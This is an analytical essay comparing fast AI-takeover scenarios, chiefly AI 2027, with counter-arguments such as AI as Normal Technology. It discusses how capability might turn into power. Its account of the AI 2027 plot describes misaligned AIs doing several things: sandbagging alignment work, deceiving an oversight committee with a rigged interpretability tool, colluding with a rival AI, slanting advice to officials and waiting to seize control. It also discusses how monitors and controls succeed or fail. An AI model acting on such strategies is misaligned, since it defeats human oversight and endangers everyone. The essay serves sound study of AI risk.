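# How Much Real-World Power AI Capability Confers: Fast-Takeover Stories and Their Counter-Scenarios

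## The dispute over turning capability into control

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much power a system smarter than every human could gain, and how soon. Some expect such a system to take control of governments, industry and armed forces within a few years. Others accept that it may be that intelligent but doubt that intelligence alone would give it much power, because it would still have to win people's trust, get factories to build things for it and overcome opponents who try to stop it.

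Much of the argument takes the form of scenarios. In a fast-takeover story, misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) goes from roughly human-level research ability to control of the world within a few years. In counter-scenarios, written as replies or alternatives to these stories, capability brings control slowly, partially or not at all.

A good deal of policy depends on who is right. If intelligence turns into control easily, safety depends almost entirely on giving the first very capable system the right goals. If it doesn't, people will have later chances to stop a system with the wrong goals, and monitoring, cybersecurity and rival systems can all help.

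Highly capable AI is no longer hypothetical. In his newsletter *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, listed milestones from the past few years. An AI system passed the bar exam in March 2023. Later systems achieved silver-medal and then gold-medal results at the International Math Olympiad, in July 2024 and July 2025, and co-authored new mathematical proofs. Since Clark's list appeared in May 2026, AI has proved theorems that had gone unproved for decades. The economy has changed much less. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noted in May that growth was average and unemployment was still under 5 percent, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

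One camp can take those two facts as evidence that capability turns into effects slowly, while the other can take them as a sign that the systems were not yet capable enough. Growth figures are also a poor measure of the power at issue, because a system that a few hundred officials and generals relied on every day could have a great deal of influence before any of it showed up in GDP.

### Capability, power and what lies between them

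Capability is how well a system performs cognitive tasks, regardless of its permissions or equipment. An architect who can design a sound house while stuck in an airport has that capability even without a site or a client.

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes despite resistance. An architect has some power if a house gets built even though the neighbours object. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power more broadly as "the ability to modify one's environment". The narrower definition suits a takeover better because people would try to stop one.

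A conversion step is one link between capability and control, such as winning trust, earning money or defeating armed resistance. For an architect, getting a planning permit is a conversion step, because she can design a house but needs other people's permission to build it.

A ceiling is a level of performance that more intelligence cannot improve on, because the remaining error comes from the task itself. For example, an architect might be asked in January whether it will rain on the September day when the roof goes on. The architect can give the average for the season, and a far more intelligent architect could do little better.

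A bottleneck is an input, such as labour, materials or time, whose shortage slows a process however good the planning is. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where more pilots don't help much. Economists would call this a low marginal return to pilots. Amodei proposes that people think about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale.

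Cleverness can find a way around a bottleneck, but not around a ceiling. An architect who is short a crane can order another or design a roof that needs none, but she has no comparable way around the September rain.

### The chain a takeover story needs

A takeover story has to bring its AI through a series of conversion steps. The details vary, but most versions need some form of these:

1. Access: the system can reach computers, accounts and people beyond the machines that run it.
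2. Trust: people with authority act on its advice or hand decisions over to it.
3. Money: it can pay for chips, electricity, land and staff.
4. Labour: human workers do the wiring, hauling and repairs that software cannot do.
5. Machines: robots, factories and power stations replace those workers.
6. Victory over resistance, or irreversible dependence: the system can defeat anyone who tries to stop it, or people rely on it so heavily that they can no longer afford to switch it off.

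Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. A system might have influence with every government, unlimited credit and a million willing workers, but need thirty years to build robots that can keep a power station running. Until then it depends on the workers, any of whom may find out what they are working towards. If it also had the robots, but a rival of about equal strength guarded half the world's industry, it would be enormously powerful but still not in control. If it lacked only trust, nobody would act on its advice, however good that advice was.

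A takeover story looks fragile if it depends on a single chain of steps, but less so if the AI has several routes to control. If each of six steps had a 0.8 probability of working, given that the earlier ones had worked, the probability that all six worked would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 0.26. Other routes may exist, since an AI that cannot earn money might steal it, and a weapon that needs little industry would let it do without most of the machines it would otherwise need. With three independent routes, each as likely to work as the first, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 0.6. Real routes would not be independent, because a system that handles people badly would do worse on all of them, so the true figure on these made-up numbers lies between 0.26 and 0.6.

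The most general reply to critics who find a weak link in a takeover story is that a much smarter system would find a route nobody has thought of. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) accept a version of this in *AI 2027*, the best-known fast-takeover story, and compare guessing such a system's strategy to predicting the chess moves of a far better player. But they don't rest their case on it, because they think a story that merely asserted the AI would find a way to win would lose much of its value. That seems right, since critics can check a concrete chain of events but can neither test nor rule out a route that nobody has described.

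### Three accounts and the links they dispute

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, an AI easily wins the confidence of the US government, directs a vast build-up of robots and kills almost everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the plot would still make sense if the AI were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Events nearly go the other way only in an early committee vote on whether to keep using a system that its own developers suspect.

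Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discussed the steps between capability and control in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He expects superintelligences (systems much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) to get money because investors would be eager to provide it, and government support because delay would mean falling behind China. He thinks they could simply buy factories, and pointed out that OpenAI was already worth more than every American carmaker except Tesla combined. He doubts the pace at which those factories would switch to making robots. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040.

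*AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, places the difficulty early in the path from capability to control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. They deny that capability must turn into power, because organisations adopt technology slowly and can limit and monitor what a system does, and because they think people already perform near the ceiling in forecasting and some kinds of persuasion. In the podcast interview *Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025), Kapoor said that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they wield power in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay expressly leaves out military AI, which is an important gap because the army is among the institutions that hand over the most to AI in *AI 2027*.

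The two teams later compared their expectations in a joint article, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* team thinks that superintelligence and nanofactories may arrive within a decade, while the *AI as Normal Technology* team thinks that economic growth will stay gradual, as with earlier technologies. They disagree partly about capability itself. In a separate reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to invalidate any calculation about what it cannot do. Someone who rejects that forecast can reject the takeover story without having any view about how readily capability turns into control.

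In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to *AI 2027* without disputing its timetable, although he expects things to take longer. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin thinks the hard step is the last one, turning capability into control, because other people would also have advanced AI and could use it to defend themselves against engineered diseases, hacking and manipulation. Kokotajlo answers that by then the leading AIs would have absorbed or outmanoeuvred their competitors, leaving nobody with a trustworthy system strong enough to build those defences.

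### Ceilings, delays and opposition

Objections to takeover stories often conflate three claims: that intelligence has limits, that physical processes take time, and that opponents respond. A person can accept any one of these without the others, and each is supported by a different kind of evidence.

Some of the limits on intelligence that Amodei lists are ceilings, and others are delays. Intrinsic complexity and physical laws set ceilings. Amodei thinks that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, only marginally further ahead than people and computers can today. The speed of the outside world causes delays, since cells in a dish grow at their own pace. Missing data falls somewhere between the two. Particle physicists cannot reason their way to the right theory without results from an accelerator, but a cleverer physicist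 might get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Amodei's remaining item, constraints from humans, covers laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. He has in mind an AI that respects these constraints. A misaligned system would respect them only as far as somebody enforced them, so in a takeover story they count as opposition to the AI.

If performance flattens out as skill rises, that suggests a ceiling, though it may only reflect the limits of the people or systems tested. Alexander makes an ingenious argument of this type about charm. If nature capped running speed at 15 miles an hour, he reasons, many athletes would bunch up just below the cap. Instead, Usain Bolt is alone at the far end of a bell curve. Alexander thinks the most charismatic politicians are too, which would mean that human persuaders have not reached the limit either. This is some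 reason to think there is room above the best humans, but it doesn't show how much, or how far the extra charm would sway a listener with something to lose.

A ceiling on AI capability also doesn't by itself settle how much power AI could gain. Some critics infer that AI will stay weak because hard problems require so much computation. One of Gwern's objections in *Complexity no Bar to AI* is that a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns. For example, a trader whose forecasts are right slightly more often than everyone else's can end up with most of the money.

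Evidence about delays comes from engineering and economic history, and the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of precedent. Alexander's example is Willow Run, the bomber plant that the US government asked Ford to build in the Second World War, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the request. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence manages a comparable conversion in one year, a step he admits he is sceptical about. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the example of electrification, where productivity gains did not appear until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to reorganise their buildings and workforce around the new motors. The builders of Willow Run had almost unlimited money and official backing, which ordinary factory owners lacked. Which precedent fits an AI build-up therefore depends partly on how much trust and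 money the AI has already gained.

The delay also depends heavily on how long a stock of robots or factories takes to double. Growing the stock about a thousandfold takes ten doublings, which is a decade if it doubles every year and two centuries if it doubles every twenty years, roughly the pace that Kokotajlo and colleagues give for the modern economy.

Opposition is harder to study because it depends on who else has capable AI at the time, whether that AI is trustworthy and whether attack or defence is easier. Governments and companies can change some of these conditions, none of which is fixed by the nature of intelligence or matter.

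A delay only postpones a takeover unless somebody uses the time to prevent it. In the comments on Buterin's reply, Kokotajlo wrote that aligned AIs six months behind the leading system would probably lose to it. The researcher Tom Davidson disagreed, thinking that a six-month gap seems fine if physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, raised a problem that more time would not solve. If several superintelligences exist and none of them is aligned, they may prefer to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains.

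## How the AI in AI 2027 gains control

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, misaligned AIs strike the kind of bargain Finnveden describes, at humanity's expense. This happens late, when the American AI already runs most of what matters. It gains that power almost entirely with people's permission. They give it research to do, then ask its advice, then let it manage factories, and each step makes the next easier to justify.

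### From research tool to adviser

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly fifty times faster. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks much more reliably than honesty. As a result, its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it gives almost no weight to what people want.

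Agent-4 stays with its makers at this point, whereas the AI in many older takeover stories escapes. Co-author Eli Lifland explained why in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. The leading companies control most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the systems still inside those companies, and the further it spread, the more likely someone would notice. An AI that stays already has the chips and a route to the people who run the company and later the government. Lifland thinks an AI has the strongest reason to escape when it can't pass its goals on to its successor, because it will then lose its position anyway.

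In AI 2027, Agent-4 begins designing a successor, Agent-5, that will serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain, the company that built it. Agent-4 does nearly all the research and also handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity. OpenBrain provides the chips and places a good deal of trust in Agent-4.

The plan nearly fails. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's network improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing them badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity repeatedly suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover. The safety team asks to shelve Agent-4, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials then votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

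The takeover would have stopped there if two votes had gone the other way, as they do in the alternative ending. OpenBrain locks the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, so they have to write to one another in English. Researchers ask isolated older copies the same questions. The copies can't coordinate their lies, so they contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. This works because the researchers still understand enough of the science to ask good follow-up questions. In the race ending, they no longer understand enough a month later.

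Agent-5 arrives in November 2027. From the company's emails and chat logs, it works out which evidence would alarm the committee and which would reassure it. It makes sure the committee sees only the reassuring evidence, and the committee grants it more autonomy. A footnote in *AI 2027* gives one example of the deception, a fake interpretability tool (software for reading what a neural network is thinking) that gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. A second tool from a trustworthy source might have exposed the fraud, but OpenBrain monitors Agent-5 with two obsolete models and Agent-4, which is colluding with Agent-5.

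By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress are consulting Agent-5 directly, most of them for hours a day. Its advice is better and faster than any human staff could give, and they share secrets with it and let it influence their decisions. Officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. Agent-5 slants its advice slightly, brokers favours between politicians, and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. To stop it now, officials would have to give up the best adviser they have ever had, and the evidence against it is only circumstantial, such as a tendency to play down arguments for actions against its interests.

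### Factories, weapons and a false peace

In 2028 Agent-5 tells the US military that China is using its own AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises that within months it can provide arms to resist them. In Beijing, DeepCent's AI makes the same argument about America. Each government's build-up helps confirm the other's fears. The generals set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop.

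Both countries create special economic zones, where the government waives most regulation and AI acts as central planner. Agent-5 provides the designs and directs the building work in detail, talking to workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come to work there for very high salaries. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month, a figure that depends on a disputed estimate of how fast factories can multiply.

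During this build-up the AI still depends heavily on people, so a long strike, a refusal to waive the rules or a cut in supplies from the ordinary economy would hurt it badly. None of these happens in the story, partly because Agent-5 manages the economic transition so well that people are happy to lose their jobs, and partly because neither government will slow down while the other is building.

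DeepCent's AI could still cause trouble for Agent-5. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same if it could, and the two agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 they propose a peace deal under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe it will look after both nations, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs. People provide the treaty and the international monitors, who can confirm that the new chips are installed but depend on the AIs for information about the new system's goals. One honest AI on either side could have stopped the deal by warning its government.

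Consensus-1 then gets permission to expand into areas where people live. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons to remove the people in its way. The weapons silently infect almost everyone before a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill the survivors. By then it needs nothing from humans, and only a defence that it had not captured could stop it. Whether such an attack would work against well-prepared defenders is a separate dispute. People would have lost control whether or not the AI killed them, and Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone below 50 percent, because keeping people alive would take very few of its resources.

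### How much of this is persuasion?

*AI 2027* includes a note on "superpersuasion" for readers who would scoff at an AI that can talk anyone into anything. Kokotajlo and colleagues think such persuasion might be possible, but they left it out of the scenario because they aren't sure that even a superintelligence could do it to a typical person. Agent-5 uses only ordinary office politics and lobbying, though it is much better at them than people are, and the plot would still work if it had only a corporate lobbyist's skill. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the team debated the subject and ended up "weakly predicting" that superhuman persuasion is possible. He thinks assuming the opposite wouldn't change the scenario much.

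At each turning point, people cite the race with China as a reason to continue, whatever the size of the lead. In October, before the 6–4 vote, executives and the less worried researchers argue for carrying on because DeepCent is only two months behind, which makes the lead too small to risk. In November, China's leader, frightened by evidence that the AIs may be misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leadership treats the lead as too valuable to give up and asks the president why he would stop while winning. He agrees to continue. Agent-5 may have coached the leadership, but people could make this argument without superhuman help.

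The institutions are also inclined to agree when Agent-5 asks for more autonomy. OpenBrain's leaders sit on the committee that is supposed to oversee the company, and the Defense Department has been buying OpenBrain's services since 2026. By the time of the request, the committee has already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since.

Without China in the scenario, OpenBrain might still win the early votes, since it has American competitors and a lot of money at stake. The events of 2028 would be much harder to explain, because generals hand over weapons and governments waive their own rules in the belief that the other side is doing the same. A pause agreement that both governments could verify would therefore prevent more of the scenario's events than making the population immune to manipulation would.

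The comparison with a lobbyist slightly understates Agent-5's advantages, because no lobbyist builds the lie detector his clients use on him or designs the system that monitors him. Kokotajlo and colleagues do acknowledge some of its other advantages, such as giving better advice than anyone else. The plot therefore requires officials to depend on the AI's work and have no independent way to check it, but it doesn't require the AI to have much charm.

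That condition is easier to meet when one company is far ahead. Lifland told AXRP that the team began drafting in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to have a clear lead, and that by the time the race looked closer, changing the story would have meant rewriting too much of it. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that if three companies were level, each AI might influence only a third of the government. Lifland thought the government would probably come to trust one of them most, but he was unsure. He agreed that people could use the other AIs to watch for a rogue one. That only helps if at least one of them is honest, and in the story the only serious rival is just as misaligned as Agent-5.

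Freely available AI doesn't provide a check either. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that it is a year or two behind the leading companies' AI, and in the scenario AI takes about that long to reach superintelligence.

### Why the AI waits

Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, when there is enough disruption to create a pretext. It holds back because people could still "pull the plug", and they have nuclear weapons and greater physical strength. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. It hopes to colonise space, and starting a few years late would reduce what it could eventually reach by only a tiny share, while a failed coup might lose it everything. If the delay lost it a millionth of that total, for example, even a one-in-a-thousand improvement in its chance of success would justify waiting.

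The delay also gives the AI time to reach industrial independence, meaning that it can power, repair and extend its own hardware without human workers. An AI that killed everyone in 2027 would have nobody to keep the power stations running, but by 2030 Consensus-1 has robots that can do this work.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call December 2027 probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future, yet the AI goes on needing them for much of the next two years. These claims are compatible because people in 2028 could still physically shut down the data centres, but they see no reason to and would ask Agent-5 whether it was a good idea. The AI's control at that stage depends on their mistaken trust, which could collapse overnight. Lifland conceded to AXRP that it might be "a bit of a weird combination" for the AI to be sure that people won't turn on it but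 unsure that it can survive without them. He added that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

In the story, waiting makes the AI's position safer, because people trust it more with each week that it doesn't betray them. But waiting also leaves two more years in which a leak or an honest rival could expose it. A real system might not keep a clean record for that long. Agent-4 aroused suspicion within weeks, and an Agent-5 that made one visible mistake in 2028 would face officials who had already heard the warnings.

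### Is the story possible to refute?

From October 2027 onwards the story is guesswork, which Kokotajlo and colleagues compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A critic could object that this makes the story very hard to refute, because a defender can always say the AI would find a better move. Many of the details are also replaceable. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that once everyone defers to misaligned AIs, the outcome is "overdetermined", and that the biological attack is just one mechanism. He recalled that the team had thought the AIs had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of ending up with the particular goals in the story.

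Some of this flexibility is fair. Any detailed forecast will contain unlikely details, and Lifland pointed out that a story built from the most likely event each month would have too few surprises. For example, it would leave out a shock with a 3 percent chance each month, even though such a shock has about a two-in-three chance of happening at least once in three years.

However, the outcome is overdetermined only once people already defer to the AI. The earlier steps are much easier to dispute because they are mostly about how executives, officials and generals would behave, and a critic can know as much about that as the scenario's writers do. Someone who thinks that a real committee would have shelved Agent-4, or that the Pentagon would insist on a second opinion, has a serious objection, and appealing to the AI's superhuman cunning does not answer it. Lifland was disappointed that so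 few people had written good alternative scenarios.

### New dates for the same plot

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 team had moved its forecast for superintelligence back to about 2034. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) said the coverage exaggerated the change. The team's single most likely year had been 2027, while the new figure came from a model run with median settings. Those settings were Lifland's, but the articles attributed the result to Kokotajlo.

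The forecasters' own median dates moved less. Between the scenario's publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

Since then the dates have moved slightly closer again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, estimates that events are moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Their next milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's simplest method starts from his estimate that AI now doubles programmers' speed. He assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months and that the milestone comes at a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would have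 to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, putting the milestone in spring 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note that the team's 2040 date is a proposal, not a prediction.

None of these updates changes the steps by which the AI gains control, but some of the assumptions behind those steps look different now. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies into a national project in mid-2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concludes that this has probably not happened, although the scenario's Chinese lag of about six months seems roughly right. Because fear of China motivates so much of the plot, this difference matters more than a delay of a year or two. Lifland also now expects a closer race between American companies. In January 2026, AI Futures Project published a scenario by Steven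 Veld in which several superhuman AIs compete for control, and one of them deliberately lets China steal it.

A slower path to superintelligence would also change the story. In *AI 2027*, getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months. Lifland told AXRP that his median for roughly the same stretch is two years, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. OpenBrain's committee had only weeks between the first good evidence against Agent-4 and the arrival of a successor that nobody could understand. With several years, it could vote again if its first decision was wrong.

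## AI as Normal Technology and the claim that intelligence is not power

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains control mostly because officials keep giving it more to do. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI would get its power mainly from people, but they expect people to grant it much less. Their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* depends on distinguishing intelligence from power, and on the claim that more intelligence would hardly help with some important tasks. Narayanan was still defending the essay a year and a half later, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

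### Where human power comes from

Writers on superintelligence often rank animals, humans and AI on a single scale of intelligence, with AI far above humans. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to rank species this way. They also think the comparison should be about power rather than intelligence. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their prehistoric ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Their greater power comes from knowledge, tools and technology, including AI. Judged by power, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

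On this view, better AI also makes people more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor even deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with AI. They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They think few real jobs are like that. For example, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts of controlling a nuclear reactor, and people stay in charge of the whole system.

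The history supports only the weaker conclusion that intelligence alone isn't enough for power, since a prehistoric genius without metal or writing couldn't do much. But no other animal built up a comparable stock of tools, and *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an online reply to the essay, asks where technology came from if not from intelligence. It also discusses podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's point that the most powerful people in the world aren't the smartest. They don't need to be, because they can hire physicists.

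### Two places to break the chain

Narayanan and Kapoor diagram the route to disaster in two steps. Growing capability leads to growing power, and power leads to loss of control. The diagram contrasts two views of which step people can prevent. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop a very capable system from becoming powerful, so they work on alignment to ensure that such a system would still act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of relying on alignment and want to stop capability from turning into power.

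Narayanan and Kapoor think that ordinary caution will do much to keep AI under control. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make any important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor would also add restrictions, many of them borrowed from cybersecurity and safety engineering. Each system would have only the access its task requires, auditors would check it, and circuit breakers would halt it if it crossed a preset limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would either start approving actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor.

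These tests would catch a clumsy system much more reliably than a patient, deceptive one. Agent-5 doesn't take orders too literally, and it wins promotion because its work is excellent. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to look for lies, and put further defences outside the system. In *AI 2027*, the examination fails because Agent-5 supplied the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer therefore needs inspectors whose tools and AI assistants are independent of the system under inspection, which is a stronger requirement than a good work record.

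### Irreducible error

In the long run, nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, and a superintelligence with the same information as a person would do no better. This is irreducible error, which remains because the outcome is partly a matter of chance.

Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p*, given everything the forecaster could know, and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is:

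*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The *p*(1 − *p*) part comes from chance, and better judgement can reduce only the rest. The lowest possible average score is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.16 for an event with a 20 percent chance. Someone who wrongly gives that event a 30 percent chance scores 0.17 on average, only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster. This small gap is why Narayanan and Kapoor think better reasoning can soon stop helping.

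A close election a year away is fairly like the coin, because the result may depend on a scandal or recession that hasn't happened yet. Chess involves no chance, so further thought keeps helping. The same goes for mathematical proofs and software flaws, which are there for anyone clever enough to find. *AI is not normal technology* also gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where people had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90. Speed doesn't obviously explain that gap, and people were evidently far from the limit.

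The comparison with a coin toss fits persuasion less well than it fits forecasting. Someone who refuses to hand over her savings has reasons, and a better argument might overcome them. If there is a limit to how persuasive an AI can be, it probably comes from people's interests and their freedom to walk away. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the limits on both forecasting and persuasion to the same kind of randomness, so their claim about persuasion has less support.

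Several steps in a takeover story, such as hacking and designing weapons, are more like playing chess than predicting a coin toss, because greater ability keeps improving the results, although these steps may run into delays. Limits on forecasting and persuasion would mostly restrict how far ahead an AI could plan and how easily it could win people's trust.

### What exactly they predict

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are most confident when the humans work in teams, especially teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

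The condition about self-interest rules out much of the apparent counter-evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss tests in which language models tried to change people's beliefs or persuade them to donate a £20 bonus to charity. The subjects lost nothing by changing a belief, and people often give to charity anyway. Success in such tests is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

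The forecasting claim would be clearly refuted if an AI consistently beat trained teams equipped with simple tools, by a meaningful margin, on a broad set of geopolitical questions. The persuasion claim would be clearly refuted if an AI got people to act seriously against their own interests more often than skilled human persuaders could. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a margin counts as meaningful. They also admit they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience and poor calibration (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen).

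Others have tried to make the forecasting prediction more precise. *AI and Its Consequences* put a 60 percent probability on AI meaningfully outperforming most trained humans by the end of November 2026. AI could meet this standard either by beating expert forecasters who worked without AI or by getting a lower Brier score than a respected platform such as Metaculus on a representative set of questions. The expert comparison is easier for AI to win than the original one, because the original lets the humans work in teams and use tools.

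In July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander judged the best forecasting bots and the best human forecasters too close to tell apart, and proposed watching whether the bots keep improving. He generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but wrote that he had thought about their prediction about forecasting longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. If AI stops improving once it matches the best humans, he will take more seriously the idea that there is something special about that level, in persuasion and research as well. If it keeps improving, he thinks people should expect the same in other skills. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

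### Is the ceiling where people happen to be?

Alexander had already replied to the essay for the AI Futures Project. He accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. He argues that a writer in 1980 would have wrongly placed the limit at professional pundits, a writer in 2010 at individual superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments), and a writer in 2020 at teams of superforecasters. However, he concedes in a footnote that the limits of forecasting are so poorly understood that they could be anywhere, "including exactly where we are now".

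Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 with a guide to their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that Alexander had mistaken their claim for one about human biology, although they had stressed that human ability comes largely from tools. They also clarified that irreducible error can change over time. Better polls lead to better forecasts, and AI may help people forecast better too. But they don't think forecasting is like chess, where enormous computing power gives a machine a decisive advantage. They think trained teams with fairly simple software can get almost all the useful information out of the available data.

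The formula above illustrates their point about polls. Suppose a new poll would move a good forecaster's estimate from 20 percent to either 5 or 35 percent, with equal odds. The floor would fall from 0.16 to about 0.14 on average. That is a bigger gain than the forecaster who wrongly said 30 percent could get from perfect reasoning without the poll. Much of the progress that Alexander describes could have come from data and methods that anyone can adopt, and if so, it doesn't count against their argument. It is hard to tell how much more forecasts can improve, because nobody can observe *p* directly.

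This reply works better for public forecasting contests than for *AI 2027*. Agent-5 reads its makers' emails and chat logs, so it has information about their decisions that an outside forecaster would lack. It also influences many of the events it needs to predict.

*AI is not normal technology* uses the history of chess to make a different case against the ceiling. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 but lost the rematch in 1997. Kasparov then promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. He argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computer alone, but the human partner had become useless by about 2013, according to the reply.

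The story of centaur chess is a serious problem for the claim that AI can't be more intelligent than people working with AI. If every improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the team, the claim is true almost by definition. It has substance only if the person adds something, and in chess people eventually stopped adding anything. The story is weaker evidence about forecasting, because chess has no irreducible error and a computer can always gain by searching deeper. *AI is not normal technology* also overstates the case when it describes both predictions as "already being falsified". Its evidence includes language models overtaking the median member of the public at forecasting and often beating people in debates, but Narayanan and Kapoor didn't rule out either of these.

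Even if AI capability never exceeded that of the best humans, this limit might not provide much safety. Alexander points out that people would still face minds as capable as Einstein or Machiavelli, running many times faster and copied at will. Copying doesn't improve forecasting, since a thousand identical forecasters predict an election no better than one, but a thousand hackers or engineers can do far more than one.

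### Who would grant the power?

If human power comes from tools and organisation, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, AI might gain power in the same way. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI systems already use tools, will be able to absorb other intelligences more literally than people can, and can hire both humans and other AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that an AI needs permission, money or stolen access to do these things, and that people can withhold permission and money.

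Competition makes withholding them harder. Alexander thinks the boldest adopters will set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at cautious ones such as hospitals. The adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. Alexander cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. He also cites $800 million in Defense Department contracts with four AI companies, which came earlier than in the scenario. *AI is not normal technology* adds that the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful purposes".

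Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies often race to cut corners on safety, but they think regulation can stop this by making companies bear the consequences. Their example is self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They expect less of a race between countries, since a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly harms itself, as with nuclear power. They admit that social media went differently, because its harms are much harder to trace to the product.

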